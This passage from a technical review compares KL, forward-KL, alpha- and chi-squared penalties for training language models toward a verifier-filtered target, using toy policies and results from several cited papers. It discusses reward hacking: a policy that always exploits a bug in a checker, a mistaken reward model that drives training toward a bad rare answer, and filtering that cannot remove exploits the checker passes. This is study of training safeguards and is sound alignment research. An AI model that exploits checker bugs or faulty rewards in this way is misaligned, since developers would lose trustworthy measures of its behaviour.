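The protection is much weaker for events that are merely rare. If the target gives E a probability of e^(−20), about two in a billion, and the reverse KL is only 0.1 nats, the formula's upper bound on the policy's probability of E is about 4%. The exact maximum is about 0.7%, still more than three million times the target's probability.

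Reverse KL penalises concentration lightly by comparison. A policy that always produces the same output y has a reverse KL of log(1/p(y)). In the five-output example, with the target at 90% validity, always producing output 2 gives a reverse KL of 0.93 nats and makes that output 4.5 times as likely as under the reference model, although the cap is 2. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for y to the target's, so large violations of the cap add few nats. The penalty is larger for long texts, because each has a tiny probability. Always producing one text with target probability e^(−100) gives a reverse KL of 100 nats, but at β = 0.001 that lowers J by only 0.1.

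### What a small forward KL guarantees

Forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any output the target can produce. A small forward KL also limits how much the policy can underweight any group of outputs. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the target and the forward KL is 0.01 nats, the policy must produce that group at least 6.3% of the time.

Forward KL doesn't directly penalise what the policy does where the target has no probability. Suppose the policy samples from the target 99% of the time and from some other distribution s the remaining 1%. Its probability for every output is at least 0.99 times the target's, so the forward KL is at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. This holds for any s, including one that always produces the most harmful text the model can write. If the target gives that text a probability of e^(−20), this policy's reverse KL is 0.14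 nats, and if the target gives it zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite.

A small forward KL of ε to the filtered model limits the total failure rate to about ε, but it doesn't limit how bad the failures are.

### Three policies in the five-output example

In the five-output case, Dymetman compares two imperfect policies, here called A and B. Policy A is 0.93 times the filtered model plus (0, 0, 0, 0.028, 0.042), so its valid outputs keep their original proportions. Policy B is (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), which fails less often but mostly produces output 3.

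Adding a sixth output shows what forward KL doesn't measure. This output is invalid and dangerous, and its reference probability is one in a billion. Policy C gives it a probability of 7% and divides the other 93% in proportion to the filtered model's probabilities.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Largest ratio to the reference model | 1.86 | 4.9 | 70 million |
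| Reverse KL to tilted target, β = 0.455 | 0.007 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Reverse KL to tilted target, β = 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 2.55 |
| Reverse KL to tilted target, β = 0.001 | 69.7 | 20.5 | 71.1 |
| Forward KL to filtered model | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Policy A stays within the cap of 2, so the average of any non-negative measure of harm, known or unknown, is at most 1.86 times its average under the reference model. If output 3 turned out to be a false pass, A would produce it 33% of the time and B 88%.

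At β = 0.455, reverse KL ranks the three policies sensibly. Below the earlier threshold of about β = 0.064, it ranks B above A. Forward KL ranks A well above B but cannot distinguish A from C. Reverse KL always separates A from C by about 1.4 nats, but at β = 0.001 that gap changes J by only 0.0014. Training at that setting strongly favours avoiding failures altogether, but barely favours harmless failures over dangerous ones.

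Whether a developer should choose A or B depends on how much harm a failure does. A failed proof wastes only a little computing time, so A is the better prover. If every failure reveals a password, B is better even though it is repetitive.

### How little the penalty guarantees

Training with a KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model even if it never reaches the target. Suppose only that the trained policy has at least as high a J as the reference model, which is where training began. The reference model has no penalty, so rearranging the two values of J gives

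KL(π‖a) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

For a gain of 1 at β = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats. The filtered model's divergence from the reference model is only log(1/A1), which is 6.9 nats even when the reference model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always wrote the same 1,000-token text would stay within this limit if the reference model gave each token a probability of 37%. So at this β, the penalty alone guarantees almost nothing about an imperfect policy.

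Coming close to the maximum of J gives a better guarantee, but a small β weakens it too. A policy whose J falls short of the maximum by δ has a reverse KL of exactly δ/β to the tilted target. At β = 0.001, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to 10 nats. To be sure that the policy is within 0.1 nats of the target, a developer would have to know both the maximum and the policy's J to within 0.0001. Measuring average reward that precisely takes about a million samples when validity is 99%.

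A larger β does limit optimisation. In the Lean experiment, the run with β = 0.1 raised pass@1 by 5.4 percentage points. If the gain in training was similar and the program applied the full penalty to whole proofs, the average KL from the reference model was at most about 0.5 nats. This may be why that run kept its coverage.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in a different setting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until just before its accuracy on the 2024 AIME began to fall, made that version the new reference model, and continued training with a penalty at various values of β. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy was stable but stopped improving. After 100 further steps, larger values of β had reduced KL(π‖a) sharply but KL(a‖π) much less. They conclude that the policy was losing parts of the reference distribution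 that the penalty did not protect.

The divergence measurements are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the ideal target has the same asymmetry. With A1 = 0.5 and β = 0.001, KL(p_β‖a) is 0.69 nats and KL(a‖p_β) is about 499, because the target has stopped producing wrong answers. A high KL(a‖π) could mean that the policy has lost correct answers, wrong answers or both. The main runs also used GRPO's usual KL estimate, which has the wrong gradient for a reverse KL, although another estimate gave similar accuracy. The falling accuracy is better evidence that the penalty was not enough. Adding one verified answer from the reference model to every group of samples stabilised accuracy, which suggests that the policy benefits from training on correct answers it might otherwise lose.

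### Adjusting the balance with α

The α-divergences used by Kruszewski and colleagues split into a part for failures, which they call leakage, and a part for wrong proportions, which they call shape. Policy A has no shape error, so its whole divergence is leakage:

| α | A, leakage | B, leakage | B, shape | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
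| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 2.63 |

The shape term hardly changes with α, while the penalty for leakage grows without limit as α approaches 1. The preferred policy switches from A to B at α of about 0.92. Raising α therefore affects the choice between these two policies in much the same way as lowering β does under reverse KL.

No value of α distinguishes policy A from policy C. The filtered model gives every invalid output zero probability, so the leakage term counts failures without regard to how unlikely they were under the reference model. All the α-divergences share this weakness with forward KL, and raising α helps only by making failures rarer overall. A tilted target with a moderate β still reflects which failures were unlikely under the reference model, because it never reduces any output's probability to zero.

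Kruszewski and colleagues also warn in their ethics statement that their method preserves more diversity "at the cost of less strict adherence to the verifier's feedback". They see little risk of harm in theorem proving, where the checker catches every failure, but worry more about weaker adherence when developers use such methods to make a model follow particular policies or behave in particular ways. They suggest that checking the model's outputs during use may help.

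### Rejection sampling after training

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, do exactly this. They train a policy toward the filtered model by forward KL, then sample from it repeatedly until an output passes the check. If μ is the policy's validity and π_valid is the distribution of outputs that pass, they show that

KL(p*‖π) = KL(p*‖π_valid) + log(1/μ).

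This is the leakage-and-shape split at α = 0. The filter removes the leakage by rejecting failed attempts, so the system needs 1/μ attempts per output on average. The shape error remains. Neither term is negative, so a small forward KL guarantees both that few attempts fail and that the final outputs are close to the filtered model in forward KL.

Filtering suits a forward-KL policy because it removes the failures that forward KL penalises only lightly. After filtering, policies A and C both match the filtered model exactly, and C's dangerous output never reaches the user. Both need 1.08 attempts per output. Policy B needs only 1.02, but output 3 still makes up 90% of its filtered outputs, compared with 36% under the filtered model.

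A developer could correct B's proportions by also discarding some of its valid outputs, keeping each with a probability proportional to p*(y)/π(y). This takes 8.8 attempts per output, because B rarely produces output 2, while sampling from the reference model takes two attempts. Training that concentrates a policy can therefore make exact sampling from the target slower than it would be without training.

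Kim and colleagues tested the method on two tasks where the reference model rarely succeeds. In one, Gemma-2B had to generate 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". In the other, a GPT-2 model had to give a very positive last sentence to a short story with a negative opening.

| Task | Passes before training | Passes after training | Attempts per output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
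| Contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| Positive ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

After filtering, the trained policy's outputs were almost as varied as those of the true filtered model. On the first task, the overlap score for two-word phrases shared between texts was 0.342 for the trained policy and 0.315 for the filtered model. Prompting the model to use the word "amazing" and then filtering gave 0.438, and the word tended to appear near the beginning. All these systems had perfect validity after filtering, so filtering alone did not preserve the reference model's proportions.

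A developer who wants a strict guarantee needs some filtering at run time, because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero.

The number of attempts needed varies greatly between prompts. A prompt at the average validity of 62% takes 1.6 attempts, but one at 1% takes 100. If the reference model's outputs pass often enough, a developer can filter them instead of training. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, by Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), reduces the number of attempts without changing the distribution, by recording which beginnings of a text have proved invalid and never sampling them again. This helps most when a checker can reject an unfinished text, as with a grammar rule. When the checker can judge only complete outputs, the method can rule out only failures it has already sampled.

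The other requirement is a verifier that works outside training. Lean can check new proofs, but the verifier for many mathematics datasets compares the model's answer with a stored one, and a user's new question has no stored answer.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another approach keeps reward training but makes large density ratios more expensive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add half the chi-squared divergence from the reference model to the usual KL penalty. If u is the ratio π(y)/a(y), the optimal policy satisfies

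u + log u = (r(y) − c)/β,

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Under KL alone, the left-hand side would be just log u. For low rewards the logarithm dominates and the result resembles the exponential tilt, but for high rewards the ratio grows only in proportion to the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before, while the limit under KL is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

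This changes the target when rewards are graded. With a yes-or-no reward, all valid outputs still share one ratio and all invalid outputs share another, so the optimum belongs to the same family as the tilted targets. Only the validity at a given β changes, falling from 90% to 76% in the five-output example at β = 0.455.

The larger difference, even with a yes-or-no reward, is in how the objective treats imperfect policies. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference model, with a reward gain of at most 1 and β = 0.001, has an average ratio of at most 2,001. It therefore cannot always produce one text unless the reference model already produced that text at least once in 2,001 attempts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a 2026 paper, includes a standard inequality which implies that

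π(E) ≤ √((1 + χ²)·a(E)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model. An event with a reference probability of two in a billion can then have a probability of at most 0.2%. The corresponding KL guarantee of 1,000 nats would permit the policy to produce it every time.

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and exploits a bug in the checker once in 10,000. At β = 0.001, a policy that always exploits the bug, with its exploits in their original proportions, has a J of 0.991, and the filtered model has 0.993, so the KL penalty barely separates them. With the chi-squared term added, the filtered model scores about 0.54 and the exploiting policy about −4, far below the reference model.

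However, the penalty slows improvement on hard prompts. If the reference model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the new optimum at β = 0.001 produces valid outputs only 10% of the time, while the KL optimum almost always does. In long outputs, small differences per token multiply into huge ratios, so the penalty can penalise ordinary changes of wording as severely as dangerous behaviour. Estimates of the penalty are also noisy, for the same reason that the weights in forward-KL training are.

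Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is wrong. A prompt has a safe answer with reference probability 0.5 and true reward 0.5. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and all other answers have a true reward of 0. The labelled comparisons happen to include neither rare answer, so the reward model may score them the wrong way round. Suppose it does, and each rare answer has a reference probability of 0.0005:

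| Policy | Probability of the bad rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL and chi-squared optimum, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| KL and chi-squared optimum, β = 0.001 | 25% | 0.38 |

A KL penalty with β = 0.145 would have achieved 0.47, so it doesn't have to fail here. But the developer would have to find that value without knowing where the reward model is wrong, whereas the combined penalty does well over a wide range of β. The paper also constructs a more elaborate case in which the KL penalty fails at every β.

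The chi-squared divergence (χ²) between the policy and the reference model limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on the policy's outputs than on the reference model's. The average error under the policy is at most roughly √((1 + χ²) × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error under the reference model. This protects against errors on rare outputs that the labelled data did not cover, but not against errors that labellers make consistently on common outputs, because more data of the same kind would reproduce them.

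### When the reward is wrong

All these methods limit how strongly training optimises the reward, but none corrects the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" because training still maximises a faulty reward, though within a smaller region. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has the same limitation, since it can pass undesirable outputs if it does not capture what the developer wants.

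Even a well-chosen divergence may compare the wrong distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on saving money. Penalising differences from the original policy in individual dosing decisions gave worse results than that policy, with either KL or chi-squared, because small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. Penalising differences in the glucose levels and doses that patients experienced improved the true reward by about a third, again with both divergences. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared bound can rule out a decline in true reward, but they also show that any improvement is difficult to guarantee.

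In the case with the buggy checker, the filtered model exploits the bug in 9% of its outputs. Forward-KL training pushes the policy toward that same 9%, and filtering its outputs afterwards with the same checker removes none of the exploits. Forward KL does offer some protection, because it would be infinite for a policy that produced no honest solutions, while the reverse KL to a small-β target would be only 2.4 nats. But the 9% is part of the target, so matching the target more closely cannot remove it. A better checker that caught nine in ten of the exploits and still passed every honest solution would reduce the filtered model's share of exploits to 1%.
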